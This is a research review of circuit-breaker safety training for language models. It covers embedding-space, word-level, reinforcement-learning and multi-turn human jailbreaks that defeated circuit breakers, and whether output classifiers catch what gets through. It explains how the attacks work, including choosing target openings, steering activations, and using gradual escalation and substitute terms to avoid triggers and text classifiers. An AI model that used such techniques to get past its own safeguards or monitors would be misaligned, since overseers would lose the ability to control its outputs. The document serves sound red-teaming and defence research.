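# Attacks that defeat circuit breakers, and whether text classifiers catch the resulting outputs

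## What are circuit breakers, and what does an output classifier add?

Circuit breakers are a form of safety training that disrupts a large language model's internal state when it begins to produce harmful content, such as instructions for a weapon or a scam email. Zou, Phan and colleagues at Gray Swan AI, Carnegie Mellon University and the Center for AI Safety introduced the method in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (2024). They offered it as an alternative to refusal training, which teaches a model to decline harmful requests, and to adversarial training, which exposes a model to known attacks until it withstands them.

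An output classifier is a separate model that reads generated text and decides whether to block it. It does not change what the protected model can write. A developer can use both defences, and has reason to, because attackers have defeated circuit breakers, notably by optimising the model's numerical input directly and by spreading a request over a long conversation. If such an attack succeeds, a classifier should fairly easily flag a fluent, complete and plainly harmful answer. It might miss a garbled one, though that answer might also be useless to the attacker.

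### What refusal training leaves in place

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It converts each token into a vector, a list of several thousand numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers that repeatedly adjust them based on the surrounding text. From the final layer, the model computes a probability for every possible next token, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The intermediate vectors are the model's internal representations, or activations. The survey *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models* (2025) defines representations as the encodings through which a model captures and processes information about a concept. The field assumes that an idea like "this text is harmful" has such an encoding. Another survey, *Representation Engineering for Large-Language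 Models* (2025), separates reading representations (finding a concept in the vectors) from controlling them (changing the vectors to steer the output), and circuit breakers are a form of control.

Refusal training works on outputs instead. Developers show the model examples of good refusals, or reward answers that human raters prefer, and the training adjusts the model's weights until refusals become likely. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) measured how far into an answer this effect reaches in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*. On a benchmark of 330 harmful instructions, Llama-2-7B-Chat, a 2023 model from Meta, began its answer with one of two stock refusal phrases 96.1% of the time. The base version of the model, which had received no safety training, wrote harmful output for 68.6% of the instructions. When the researchers forced its answers to begin with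 a refusal phrase, that figure fell to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the phrase. This suggests that much of the safety-trained model's apparent safety comes from its first few words. A comparison of the two models' token predictions on harmful answers supported this, since the predictions differed a lot over the first few tokens and much less afterwards.

Qi and colleagues attribute this to gaps in safety training. People who write training examples do not naturally write answers that get halfway into a harmful explanation and then stop. Reinforcement learning, which scores answers that the model itself generates, has a similar gap because a model that always opens with a refusal almost never produces a harmful opening to penalise. Once something gets the model past its opening words, the rest of the harmful answer is about as likely as it was in the base model. A few further training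 steps on harmful examples raised the share of harmful answers from 1.5% to 87.9%, which suggests that safety training had not removed the ability to produce them.

The leftover ability also matters more in larger models. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) stripped the safeguards from Llama-3 and Qwen-2.5 models with 0.5 billion to 405 billion parameters. It estimated dangerous capability by multiplying accuracy on a proxy test by the rate of compliance with dangerous requests. The gap between the estimates before and after the safeguards were removed widened with model size. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (Nguyen, Dras and Naseem, 2026) compared three newer training methods on models with 8 and 9 billion parameters. None of them spread refusal beyond a few fragile components while also preserving general capability and leaving safety behaviour open to small corrections.

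*Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) draws on earlier work to argue that a model may still carry the information that a request is harmful even while it writes a harmful answer. If so, a defender could use that information even when the model fails to refuse.

### Representation rerouting, step by step

Representation rerouting (RR), the main circuit-breaker method, starts with two copies of the same model. One stays frozen as a reference, and the other has LoRA adapters, which are small blocks of extra weights and the only weights that training changes. Zou and colleagues placed adapters in layers 0 to 20 and applied the rerouting at layers 10 and 20.

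The circuit-breaker set holds text that should trigger the breaker. The team had a language model without safety training write short harmful requests and answers in many categories, then discarded anything too similar to their planned test benchmark. The retain set holds text that the model should handle as before. It includes ordinary instructional conversations and a dataset that tests for exaggerated refusal. For Llama-3, which already refused often, they added examples of refusals so that rerouting would not weaken this behavior.

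The refusal habit complicates training because a model that declines at once never enters the internal state that the breaker is supposed to disrupt. The team therefore removed harmful requests from the circuit-breaker set and kept the harmful answers, so that the model processed harmful text with no request to refuse. On Llama-3, this cut the average success rate of six attacks from 5.8% to 2.5%.

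At every training step both copies process the same text from each set. For the harmful text the training computes a rerouting loss, a number that the optimiser then reduces:

L_s = ReLU(cosine similarity(r, r′))

Here r is the frozen copy's vector and r′ is the retrained copy's vector for the same text. Cosine similarity is the dot product of the vectors divided by the product of their lengths. It equals 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. ReLU turns negative numbers into 0 and leaves other numbers unchanged. For text from the retain set, the training computes a retain loss, L_r = ‖r − r′‖₂, which is the straight-line (L2) distance between the vectors.

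A two-dimensional example shows the effect. Suppose the original vector for a piece of harmful text is (3, 4), which has length 5. Before training, the copy to be retrained gives the same vector. The dot product is 9 + 16 = 25 and the product of the lengths is also 25, so the loss is 25/25 = 1. If training moves the vector to (4, −3), the dot product is 12 − 12 = 0 and the loss is 0. The table adds other vectors that training could produce, and shows what the retain loss would be for each move if the text came from the retain set.

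| New vector | Cosine similarity with (3, 4) | Rerouting loss | Retain loss for the same move |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 4) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| (6, 8) | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| (5, 0) | 0.6 | 0.6 | 4.5 |
| (4, −3) | 0 | 0 | 7.1 |
| (−3, −4) | −1 | 0 | 10 |

Stretching the vector to (6, 8) doesn't reduce the rerouting loss, which depends only on direction, and the retain loss penalises the change. Reversing the vector to (−3, −4) is no better than turning it to (4, −3), because ReLU makes the rerouting loss zero once the vector reaches a right angle. The rerouting loss also doesn't favour any particular direction at right angles to (3, 4). Only two such directions exist in two dimensions, but a real model has thousands of dimensions and so infinitely many.

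The full loss is c_s·L_s + c_r·L_r, with weights that change over the run:

c_s = α(1 − t/2T) and c_r = αt/2T

In these formulas, t is the current step, T is the total number of steps and α is a constant. For Llama-3, the team used 150 steps and set α to 10. The rerouting weight starts at almost 10, falls to 7.5 halfway through and ends at 5, while the weight on preserving harmless representations rises from almost 0 to 2.5 and then 5. Early training therefore mostly disrupts harmful representations, and later training increasingly keeps harmless ones unchanged. A run took 20 minutes on a single graphics processor.

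### What a triggered breaker writes, and the claim of generality

A triggered breaker often produces meaningless text because the loss specifies no particular representation to move harmful ones towards. Zou and colleagues describe the target as "incoherent or refusal representations". They report that a model under attack commonly starts a harmful answer, then lapses into meaningless output before it reveals anything dangerous. Refusals are more likely where the model's original refusal behaviour still works, and the extra refusals in Llama-3's retain set help preserve that behaviour. The team considered steering harmful representations towards a refusal direction or the end-of-text token, but left both to later work.

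The event is also visible inside the model. In the examples that the team plotted, the similarity between the two copies' vectors usually falls sharply from layer 10 onwards, sometimes before the model has generated a word. The vectors often grow much longer as well, although no term in the loss rewards this. Zou and colleagues suggest that a service could watch for these changes, stop the generation and tell the user why.

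*Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026), an experiment on hidden abilities, found that rerouting gates an ability and corrupts generation but does not erase the ability. An attacker may therefore be able to recover it.

Zou and colleagues nevertheless call the method attack-agnostic. The argument is that attackers can vary their inputs without limit, but a harmful answer has to pass through internal states that encode harmful content, whatever the input. If the defence disrupts those states, the defender no longer has to anticipate the input. The attacker also has to keep control through the many steps of generating an answer, and each step gives the defence another chance to stop it.

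The protection depends on which internal states the training disrupted. The training acts at two layers, on the vectors that a finite set of harmful text produces in the original model. Whether those vectors cover every state from which the model could write something harmful is an empirical question, and an attacker who can search over inputs has every reason to look for a state that the training missed. An experiment in the original paper hints at the limits of coverage. Models trained on a single category of harm resisted well within that category, but their protection in other categories depended on how closely those resembled the training data. This result concerns the kinds of harm covered more than the kinds of attack, so it does not refute the claim that the defence is attack-agnostic, though an attack-agnostic defence can still fail against some attacks.

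### The 2024 results

Scoring an attack requires a judge, which is a model or person that decides, for an experiment, whether an output fulfils a stated harmful goal. *SoK* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) surveys and benchmarks jailbreaks, which are attacks that get a model past its safety training. It defines the judge as a function that takes the response and the original harmful request and returns true or false. The function leaves out the disguised request that the attacker sent, because the disguise may hide the intent. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of harmful goals for which the judge accepts at least one output as a success.

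Zou and colleagues tested on HarmBench, a benchmark that combines a list of harmful behaviours with a range of published attacks. Rerouting reduced the average ASR from 76.7% to 9.8% on Mistral-7B-Instruct-v2 (2023) and from 38.1% to 3.8% on Llama-3-8B-Instruct (2024). Each average covers ten conditions, including the plain harmful request with no attack. The conditions also include optimised embeddings, which still succeeded for 15.7% of goals on Mistral and 9.6% on Llama-3, and prefilling, which succeeded for 4.9% and 3.3%.

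The comparison with adversarial training is probably the paper's best evidence that rerouting generalises. A Mistral model adversarially trained against one optimisation attack resisted that attack slightly better than the rerouted model, with an attack success rate of 7.8% compared with 11.2%, but it averaged 31.7% over all ten conditions.

The team judged outputs with HarmBench's language-model classifier and checked its verdicts by hand. *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (2024) reports that this classifier had a false-positive rate of 43% on a circuit-breaker model and 38% on Cygnet, a Llama-3 variant that combines circuit breakers with other controls, compared with 6% on ordinary Llama-3 8B. Across the models in that study, some false positives were answers that engaged with the request, for example by asking a clarifying question, but revealed nothing harmful. The manual check is therefore important,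 because an automated score for a circuit-breaker model deserves more suspicion than the same score for an ordinary one.

In 2024 tests, circuit breakers seemed to affect ordinary use only slightly. Scores on MT-Bench, a test of conversation and instruction-following, fell from 7.60 to 7.53 for Mistral and from 8.05 to 8.00 for Llama-3. On a sample of harmless requests from real users, refusals rose from 2.0% to 3.4% for Mistral and from 2.2% to 6.2% for Llama-3. But *AnchorRep* (Wertheizer, Himelstein and colleagues, 2026) reported that with circuit breakers, Llama-3 produced gibberish in 77% of its replies to benign requests from OR-Bench, a benchmark for excessive refusal, and Mistral in 22.1%. Both sets of results may well be right. Requests that test for excessive refusal tend to be close to the line between harmless and harmful, where the retain set and the circuit-breaker set have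 opposing effects, while ordinary conversation is mostly further from that line. Gibberish from a circuit-breaker model therefore gives a text classifier poor evidence of an attack.

Zou and colleagues limited their claim to attacks that aim to extract content a model should never produce, and to single-turn conversations, meaning one request and one answer. Later summaries sometimes omit these limits. Zou and colleagues also wrote that a model with circuit breakers can work alongside existing monitoring and protection, though they described input and output filters as cumbersome, resource-intensive and often vulnerable to attack themselves.

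### What a classifier could catch

The same software can serve as a judge or as an output classifier. A judge is given the attacker's goal and evaluates the output after the experiment. An output classifier in a running service has to decide whether to block the output, usually without a clear statement of what the user wants. Xu and colleagues used Llama Guard, Meta's series of safety classifiers, both as a judge and as a defence.

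An activation probe is also a small classifier, but it reads the model's internal activations instead of its text. The circuit-breaker team also tested probes, and the better ones performed nearly as well as rerouting against attackers who did not know about the probe. Public guard models don't have access to those activations. The four in *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026), including Llama Guard 3, used only raw text. This is a handicap for some purposes, but it could be an advantage here, because an attack that distorts the protected model's activations might mislead a probe directly, whereas a text classifier receives only the resulting words.

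A classifier that reads only the output can miss a harmful answer if an attacker gets the model to write it in an obfuscated form that makes no sense without the prompt. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a switch to a classifier that reads each output together with its input, partly to address this problem.

A classifier counts as independent only if it shares no activations with the protected model and played no part in selecting or scoring the attack. The second condition prevents a circular result, because a text classifier used to decide which attacks succeeded would by definition recognise every success.

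The benchmark by Xu and colleagues gives some reason to think that separate defences fail against different attacks. They tested circuit breakers and Llama Guard separately against the same set of attacks. On Llama-3-8B, circuit breakers had a defence success rate of only 28.7% against an attack that hides requests in programming tasks, while Llama Guard reached 93.0%. Against PAIR, in which a second language model keeps rewriting the request, circuit breakers reached 76.4% and Llama Guard scored zero. However, Xu and colleagues class Llama Guard here as a pre-filter, which screens the request before the model answers, so its score is weak evidence of whether the answer would have looked harmful. They list combining fine-tuning defences with runtime filters as an open problem.

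Recall on successes, the share of successful harmful outputs that a classifier flags, would show how well the classifier catches what gets past circuit breakers. Suppose an attack achieves 40 of 100 harmful goals, with one attempt at each, and the classifier flags 36 of the 40 harmful answers. Recall on successes is 90%, and four goals get through. The output detection rate is the share of all 100 attempts whose output the classifier flags. If it flags none of the 60 failures, that rate is only 36%, which makes the classifier look weaker than it is, because the failures may be refusals or gibberish with nothing to catch.

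No published study appears to have directly tested whether an output classifier catches the harmful text a model produces when rerouting fails. Such a test would involve breaking a circuit-breaker model, keeping the outputs that human judges accept as harmful, and running an independent classifier on them. Without that test, any answer has to rely on indirect evidence from what the broken models wrote and how classifiers handle jailbroken text from other models.

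## How did optimised embeddings and prompts defeat circuit breakers?

Circuit breakers failed when researchers searched for harmful inputs more thoroughly than the original evaluation had. Embedding-space attacks, which optimise the numerical vectors fed to the model instead of choosing words, reached an attack success rate of 100% in 2024. At first, most attacks that searched over words succeeded for a quarter of requests or fewer, but in 2025 one with a large computing budget also reached 100%. These experiments mostly used small models from 2023 and 2024, with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

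### How an embedding-space attack works

Normally, a model looks up one fixed vector for each token of the user's text. An attacker who holds the model's weights can skip the lookup and feed in any vectors at all, including ones that match no word. The attacker adds some extra vectors to the harmful request and chooses a target, usually the opening words of an answer that complies. The attacker then searches for extra vectors that make this opening likely, which means minimising a loss:

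L(e) = −Σ log p(tᵢ | x, e, t₁ … tᵢ₋₁)

Here x is the request, e stands for the extra vectors, and t₁, t₂ and so on are the tokens of the target. If a target has three tokens and the model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, the probability of the whole target is their product, 0.36, and the loss is −ln 0.36, or about 1.02. The loss would be 0 if the model were certain to produce the target.

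Because the model's calculations are smooth, the attacker can compute the gradient, which is how much the loss would rise or fall with a small change in each number of e. The attacker shifts the numbers slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, recalculates the gradient and repeats. The model's weights never change. The loss doesn't measure what the model writes after the target, so an attack can reach a very low loss and still not get a harmful answer.

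An attacker with no limit on these changes has far more freedom than one who can only choose words. In Gemma 2 9B, a 2024 Google model, each vector holds 3,584 numbers, so ten extra vectors give the attacker 35,840 numbers to adjust. A word-level attacker with ten positions can only choose ten entries from a fixed vocabulary.

Research in other areas of machine learning had led the field to expect that an unconstrained attack on continuous inputs always succeeds. With an image classifier, for example, an attacker who may change every pixel can replace a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog. The argument applies less directly to language models, because no input would work if rerouting had disrupted every internal state from which a model can write harmful text. Schwinn and Geisler (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, acknowledged that the earlier findings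 might not transfer, but they treated the low success rates in the original paper as a warning sign that the attack itself may have been flawed.

Later evidence supports their suspicion. *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026) reports that unrestricted embedding-space attacks essentially always succeeded against every method in its comparison. The successful vectors had almost the same length and direction as the starting vectors. To compare the defences usefully, the researchers had to let the attacker change only a small share of each vector, for example 112 of the 3,584 numbers in Gemma 2 9B.

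### How the success rate rose to 100%

Schwinn and Geisler attacked the two models that the circuit-breaker team had released, using the team's own evaluation script and judge. The original embedding-space attack had succeeded for 15.7% of requests on Mistral and 9.6% on Llama-3. Schwinn and Geisler replaced its optimiser, because the attack was very sensitive to step size. They also changed its starting point. The original attack started from extra vectors that all stood for the same letter, and the model would write the target opening correctly and then keep repeating that letter. Starting from the vectors of a meaningful piece of text fixed this. With these two changes, and still only one output per request, the attack succeeded for 57.2% of requests on Mistral and 51.7% on Llama-3. Schwinn and Geisler did not tune the new settings, so a more careful attacker could probably have done better.

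An attack that hits its target and then repeats a single letter produces output much like that of a triggered breaker, and a judge would rightly mark both as failures. But the letter came from the attacker's starting point, and a different starting point removed it. At least some of the failed attacks in the original evaluation therefore showed that the attack was badly chosen, not that the defence worked. It is unclear how many, because Schwinn and Geisler did not count them and introduced the new optimiser and the new starting point together.

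Schwinn and Geisler's last change was to the number of outputs they judged. They had the model write an answer at regular intervals during the optimisation, which gave 20 answers for each request, and counted the request as broken if the judge accepted any of them. The ASR on this measure was 100% for both models.

Judging 20 outputs can turn a modest success rate into a very high one. If each output independently had a 15% chance of success, the chance that all 20 would fail would be 0.85²⁰, or about 4%, so the evaluation would count about 96% of requests as broken. The table gives 1 − (1 − p)²⁰ for other values of p, the chance that a single output succeeds.

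| Chance that one output succeeds | Share of requests broken if any of 20 independent outputs counts |
|---|---|
| 1% | 18% |
| 5% | 64% |
| 10% | 88% |
| 15% | 96% |
| 20% | 99% |

However, successive outputs of one attack are not independent. They share a request, a target and a starting point, and each set of vectors is a slightly adjusted version of the previous one. In the extreme case, the attack would succeed every time on 15% of requests and never on the rest, so judging 20 outputs would leave the ASR at 15%. A real attack with an average success rate of 15% per output would have an ASR between 15% and 96% over 20 outputs.

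*Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) measured a similar effect in attacks that make many attempts against a filter. Repeating nearly the same attempt helped much less than trying something new. The study divided the attack's success with the filter by its success without it. This ratio rose from 0.56 with one attempt to 0.88 with 100 when the attacker could send 100 differently altered prompts, but only from 0.53 to 0.61 when every attempt used the same altered prompt.

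Counting a request as a success if any of 20 outputs succeeds can't explain the whole rise in the success rate against circuit breakers, because the rate was already above 50% with a single output. An attacker who can recognise a good answer needs only one, so the 100% rate is a fair measure of whether a determined attacker gets through. It is a poor guide to the attack's typical output, because up to 19 of the 20 outputs for a request could be useless.

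It also gives the judge 20 chances to make a mistake. If a judge wrongly accepted 5% of harmless outputs, and its errors were independent, a set of 20 harmless outputs would have a 64% chance of containing at least one false success. Schwinn and Geisler therefore checked some verdicts by hand. Among 20 random outputs, they found one false positive, and other outputs for the same request were real successes. Among 20 outputs that the judge had rejected, they found three that should have counted as successes. They concluded that the judge had probably not inflated the ASR.

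That conclusion is reasonable, but the samples are small. One error in 20 is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 25%. The check is also hard to reconcile with the much higher false-positive rate that *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* found for the same judge, although the outputs in that paper came from a different kind of attack.

*Accumulating attacks against circuit breaker*, an unreviewed preprint by Nafis, independently replicates both versions of the attack on the Mistral model. The original version succeeded for 18.3% of requests, slightly above the published 15.7%. The modified version, with 20 outputs per request, reached 52.8%, but Nafis does not specify whether this is a share of requests or of individual outputs. A share of outputs would be close to the 57.2% that Schwinn and Geisler found before they added more outputs, whereas a share of requests would be far below their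 100%. Nafis's hand checks found that the judge was wrong in 3 of 50 cases for the original attack and 40 of 250 for the modified one. Both experiments show that the first evaluation greatly overstated the strength of the defence.

Schwinn and Geisler also reached 100% on three models without circuit breakers: Llama-2-7B-Chat, Vicuna-7B and an ordinary Mistral-7B. The vulnerability is therefore not specific to models with circuit breakers, but circuit breakers also gave no measurable protection under this attack and scoring rule. They might still provide a smaller benefit, because a score of 100% for every model doesn't show whether one took more effort to break.

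### Attacks that search over words

A word-level attacker can only swap one token for another, which makes the search harder. The best-known method, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), uses the gradient to shortlist promising swaps, tries a batch of them and keeps the one that makes the target opening of the response most likely. The resulting prompts usually contain a stretch of gibberish. In later tests, GCG succeeded against circuit breakers only 2% to 2.5% of the time.

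Part of the reason may be the choice of target. Most attacks try to make the model start its reply with one of the same few stock openings, but a model may be vastly less likely to use one than another. *FLRT* (Thompson and Sklar, 2024), a paper from the research group Confirm Labs, reports that for one harmful request, ordinary Llama-3-8B gave one common opening word a probability of about 4 in a million and another about 8 in a quadrillion, so an attacker who aims for the second starts from a probability 500 million times lower. Models with strong safety training can also write the target opening and then go back to refusing.

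Confirm Labs tried other openings on the circuit-breaker model, and the fourth one worked. The group called this a moderate vulnerability. It reported a more serious one when it used the model's internal activations to guide the search for a prompt. In this type of attack, researchers train a copy of the model to comply with harmful requests. They then search for a prompt that makes the protected model's activations resemble the copy's while both process the same harmful answer. The search requires access to the activations, but the resulting prompt is ordinary text.

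The method is well suited to attacking circuit breakers, because the defence moves activations away from harmful states and the attack searches for a prompt that moves them towards those states. Confirm Labs reported breaking the model easily, even when the prompt also had to read fluently. But the evidence is thin, because *FLRT* mentions the result in only one sentence about initial experiments and gives no success rate for circuit breakers. The rates above 93% in its summary are for ordinary models.

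Circuit breakers held up much better against prompts optimised for a different model. Kumar, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *AmpleGCG-Plus*, trained a language model to generate gibberish to add to harmful requests, using examples that had worked against the ordinary Llama-2-7B-Chat. With 200 attempts per request, this method broke the ordinary model on 95 of 100 test requests. The team also made its own circuit-breaker version of Llama-2-7B-Chat with the published training scripts, and the same method broke it on none of the 100.

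Kumar and colleagues next tried all 520 requests in AdvBench, a standard list of harmful requests, and succeeded on 10, using 65 different additions out of as many as 104,000 attempts. They had drawn most of the generator's training requests from AdvBench, and 22 of the 65 additions already appeared in its training data, so this test was also easier than the first. They suggest that the successful prompts led to internal states that circuit-breaker training had not covered, but they did not examine the activations. The experiment shows how well the defence resists attacks learned from an undefended model, but provides little evidence about attacks designed to defeat it.

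Attacks transferred from another model can do better than this, however. *Stronger Universal and Transferable Attacks by Suppressing Refusals* (Huang et al., 2025) optimised a prompt on ordinary Llama-3 to switch off the internal feature associated with refusing. The same prompt succeeded 25% of the time against circuit breakers, compared with 2.5% for GCG run directly on the defended model. This may be because some of the apparent resistance to GCG came from the model's original refusal training, which circuit breakers leave in place.

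Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues (2025), in *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, addressed the weakness of fixed targets more directly. Their attack has the model write several answers, scores how harmful each one is, and changes the prompt to make the more harmful answers more likely. The target therefore adapts to whatever harmful answers the model can produce, instead of being a fixed opening. A judge model assigns the scores, so a text classifier has already shaped these outputs.

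On 200 HarmBench requests, with one output per request, this raised the attack success rate against the circuit-breaker version of Llama-3 from 2% to 23%. The paper's summary gives a larger rise, from 2% to 50%, but the 50% applies only to a subset of requests on which an attack had already broken ordinary Llama-3. For those requests, the researchers started from the harmful answers that the earlier attack had produced, so 23% is the fairer comparison. The defence still had some value, since the same attack succeeded for 73% of requests on ordinary Llama-3. Geisler and colleagues add that the broken circuit-breaker model often began to stutter late in its answers.

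Another experiment by Geisler and colleagues supports Confirm Labs' point about openings. They gave the conventional attack openings chosen to suit the model, and it reached 14% on the circuit-breaker model, compared with 50% for their own attack. They used only 50 requests for these side experiments, so the exact figures are uncertain. Still, better openings seem to explain some of the gap between weak and strong attacks, and feedback on the whole answer seems to explain more.

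In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) achieved the strongest word-level result, a 100% attack success rate against circuit breakers on HarmBench. They used reinforcement learning to train a language model to write attack prompts, scoring the outcome of each prompt and updating the model's weights to produce better ones. They also checked the attacks by hand to make sure none had merely exploited a flaw in the scoring, so a judge's error is unlikely to explain the result. The attack searches over text, so it doesn't rely on the unusual freedom of embedding-space attacks.

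Nasr and colleagues' explanation of why the defence failed is less convincing. They group circuit breakers with defences that train on examples of attacks, and argue that such training does not generalise to new attacks. But representation rerouting trains on harmful text, not on attacks. A better explanation is that the training missed some of the internal states it needed to disrupt. Kumar and colleagues also suspected this, but neither team tested it directly.

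Word-level success rates against circuit breakers therefore run from 0% to 100%, depending on the attack. Such a wide range is not surprising. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) argues that an attack's settings and search budget can change its success rate so much that a single figure is misleading. It cites an attack that hides requests in computer code, for which changing the programming language raised the success rate on Claude 2, a 2023 model, from 24% to 74%. A low success rate is weak evidence for a defence unless the attacker tried hard to adapt to it, but one well-checked success shows that the defence can fail.

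### How defenders can respond

The circuit-breaker team shared its code and trained models with other researchers, and helped Schwinn and Geisler with their evaluation. It does not appear to have published a rebuttal. Other researchers, including some of the attackers, have offered arguments in the method's favour.

One objection is that embedding-space attacks are unrealistic. They require the model's weights, which users of a commercial service do not have, and Schwinn and Geisler agree that this makes them an unreasonably strong test for a closed model. An attacker who does have the weights doesn't need a clever attack, because a little further training can usually remove the safety training. This is a good reason not to treat the 100% success rate as a forecast for a commercial service. The result still counts against the original claim, because Zou and colleagues had presented resistance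 to embedding-space attacks as evidence of the method's strength. Circuit breakers also failed a test that Schwinn and Geisler recommend as a sanity check.

A second argument was about how much effort an attack takes. A critic of the Confirm Labs experiment pointed out that the group had searched for a suitable opening on a single request and then reported success on that same request. The critic cared more about how much extra work a defence creates for attackers, and thought that even a fourfold increase in the number of attempts would be a strong result. Confirm Labs replied that a working opening had been very easy to find. Another reader added that even a single failure is informative when someone claims that a method makes a model robust. The critic also thought that developers could easily train against a wider range of openings. Confirm Labs doubted this, because the number of possible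 openings is huge and no model it knew of had come close to covering them.

Results from Kumar and colleagues and Geisler and colleagues suggest that the critic is partly right. Circuit breakers stopped nearly all borrowed gibberish and cut the success rate of an adaptive attack from 73% to 23%, which would matter to a developer who mostly faces casual attackers. Nasr and colleagues set a stricter standard. They assume an attacker with ample computing power, and argue that a defence is not secure in the way cryptography is if a cluster of ordinary graphics processors can break it in a day. Both standards are legitimate, but only the stricter one tests the claim that circuit breakers work against any attack.

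Defenders can also argue that a successful attack may produce answers of little use. *Improving Large Language Model Safety with Contrastive Representation Learning* (2025), which develops a related defence, acknowledges that circuit breakers are weaker against embedding-space attacks but says they lower the quality of the answers that attackers obtain. The stuttering that Geisler and colleagues observed is consistent with this. Success rates can't show how useful the answers are, because they count a barely adequate answer and an excellent one equally.

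## Why do multi-turn conversations get past circuit breakers?

Multi-turn conversations probably get past circuit breakers because earlier messages change how the model represents a harmful answer. Circuit-breaker training disrupts representations like those a harmful answer has after a direct request. When the conversation has approached the subject gradually, the model represents the same words more like harmless text, and the circuit breaker often doesn't activate.

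In 2024, people using only a chat window got harmful answers from the circuit-breaker version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct for 51.7% of the goals they tried. Researchers later retrained circuit breakers on material from multi-turn attacks. This greatly reduced attack success rates but made the models refuse more harmless requests.

### What human attackers achieved

The 51.7% comes from *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, by Li, Han and colleagues (2024) at the data company Scale AI. They recruited experienced red teamers, people who attack a model to find its weaknesses, and gave them 240 harmful behaviours from HarmBench. The red teamers couldn't see the model's weights or probabilities and weren't allowed to write the opening of its answer. The team put no guard models or other filters around the defended models, so the results measure only how well each model resisted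 on its own.

Each red teamer had at most 30 minutes per behaviour. If the first had only partial success, a second started over without seeing the earlier attempt. A human reviewer then checked every apparent success. If the reviewer rejected it, a third red teamer tried and another reviewer checked the result. The team then screened the approved successes with GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, and discarded any that failed.

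Li and colleagues tested four defences, all built on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Two were circuit breakers from Zou and colleagues: the rerouted model they released and their closed model, Cygnet. The third, latent adversarial training, teaches a model to withstand disturbances to its activations. The fourth, DERTA, teaches a model to switch to a refusal partway through a harmful answer. The table compares the human attackers with six automated single-turn attacks, which are counted together as breaking a behaviour if any of the six succeeded.

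| Defence | Human attackers | Six automated attacks combined |
|---|---|---|
| Representation rerouting | 51.7% | 8.3% |
| Latent adversarial training | 75.4% | 10.0% |
| DERTA | 87.9% | 68.3% |
| Cygnet | 70.4% | 0% (from the developers' own tests) |

The rerouted model resisted human attackers better than the other three defences did. The success rates above 70% in the paper's summary apply only to those three. Even so, attackers succeeded against the rerouted model on 124 of the 240 behaviours (51.7%). A successful attack took 13.9 minutes on average, far less time than an attacker with one harmful goal can spend.

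Attacks on Cygnet have two success rates because its breaker can end a conversation. In the public chat interface, the conversation stops as soon as the breaker detects harmful content, but the red teamers used a programming interface that let them continue. They broke 169 behaviours before the breaker fired (70.4%) and another 17 only after it had fired, for a total of 77.5%. The lower rate applies to someone using the chat interface. Stopping the conversation matters because the model could still write harmful answers after the breaker fired, as it did for those 17 behaviours.

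Cygnet also did better than the rerouted model against automated attacks but worse against people. The comparison is loose because the automated results come from the developers, who may have used a different system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before the user's first message). Still, it suggests that a near-zero score on automated attacks is weak evidence of how a model will fare against a person.

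Across the four defences, 91.6% of the successful HarmBench attacks needed more than one turn. This doesn't prove that the extra turns caused the success. No group of red teamers was limited to a single message, so the experiment can't separate the effect of a long conversation from that of a skilled person adapting to the model's responses. The automated attacks also ran with default settings, and the stronger attack by Geisler and colleagues later reached 23% on the same kind of model with single prompts. Li and colleagues warn against comparing the human and automated results one-to-one.

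Several red teamers said that the rerouted model lapsed into gibberish when certain terms came up, even in a harmless discussion. One found that a general question about doctors could produce gibberish once the answer mentioned disease. After a gibberish reply, the red teamer had to go back to an earlier point in the conversation or start again. Direct requests were therefore nearly useless, according to one of them, and the attackers moved slowly, posed as innocent or avoided sensitive terms altogether. These are impressions from a voluntary survey, but they fit the idea that the breaker responds to some familiar signs of harm, which attackers can avoid by steering the conversation carefully.

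Keeping sensitive words out of the conversation may also affect a text classifier. If the attacker and the model have settled on substitute terms, a reader might need the earlier conversation to recognize that the final answer is harmful.

Li and colleagues released 2,912 prompts from 537 successful conversations as a dataset called Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks. They removed many of the conversations about biological, chemical and computer security, and all of the models' answers, so the dataset can't show whether a classifier would have caught the original outputs. Other researchers can replay the prompts, but a model may answer differently the second time, and later prompts often depend on earlier answers.

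### The same answer after different conversations

*A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues, 2025) tries to explain why these conversations work by studying Crescendo, an attack that some of the same Microsoft researchers introduced in 2024. Crescendo is a form of multi-turn escalation, which reaches a harmful answer through a series of requests that each look acceptable. The attacker starts with an innocuous question, then keeps building on the model's own replies.

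They first automated the attack, using one language model to write the messages, for up to ten turns, and another to decide whether the result met written criteria for success. They made 20 attempts at each of ten harmful goals. The attack succeeded in 64.2% of attempts on ordinary Llama-3-8B-Instruct and in 54.2% on the circuit-breaker version. Zou and colleagues had reported an average of 3.8% for single-turn attacks on that version, though with different goals and a different judge.

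Circuit breakers helped much more with some goals than with others. The attack success rate fell from 55.6% to 7.1% for instructions for an incendiary weapon and from 68.8% to 38.5% for a blog post promoting self-harm. Those two goals account for nearly two-thirds of the total fall across all ten goals. The rate barely changed for a drug recipe, from 23.5% to 23.1%, and rose from 52.9% to 62.5% for an illegal firearm modification, though the samples are too small for the rise to mean much. Fewer than 20 attempts per goal seem to have counted, because none of these percentages is a multiple of 5%. The firearm rates would fit 9 successes in 17 attempts and 10 in 16.

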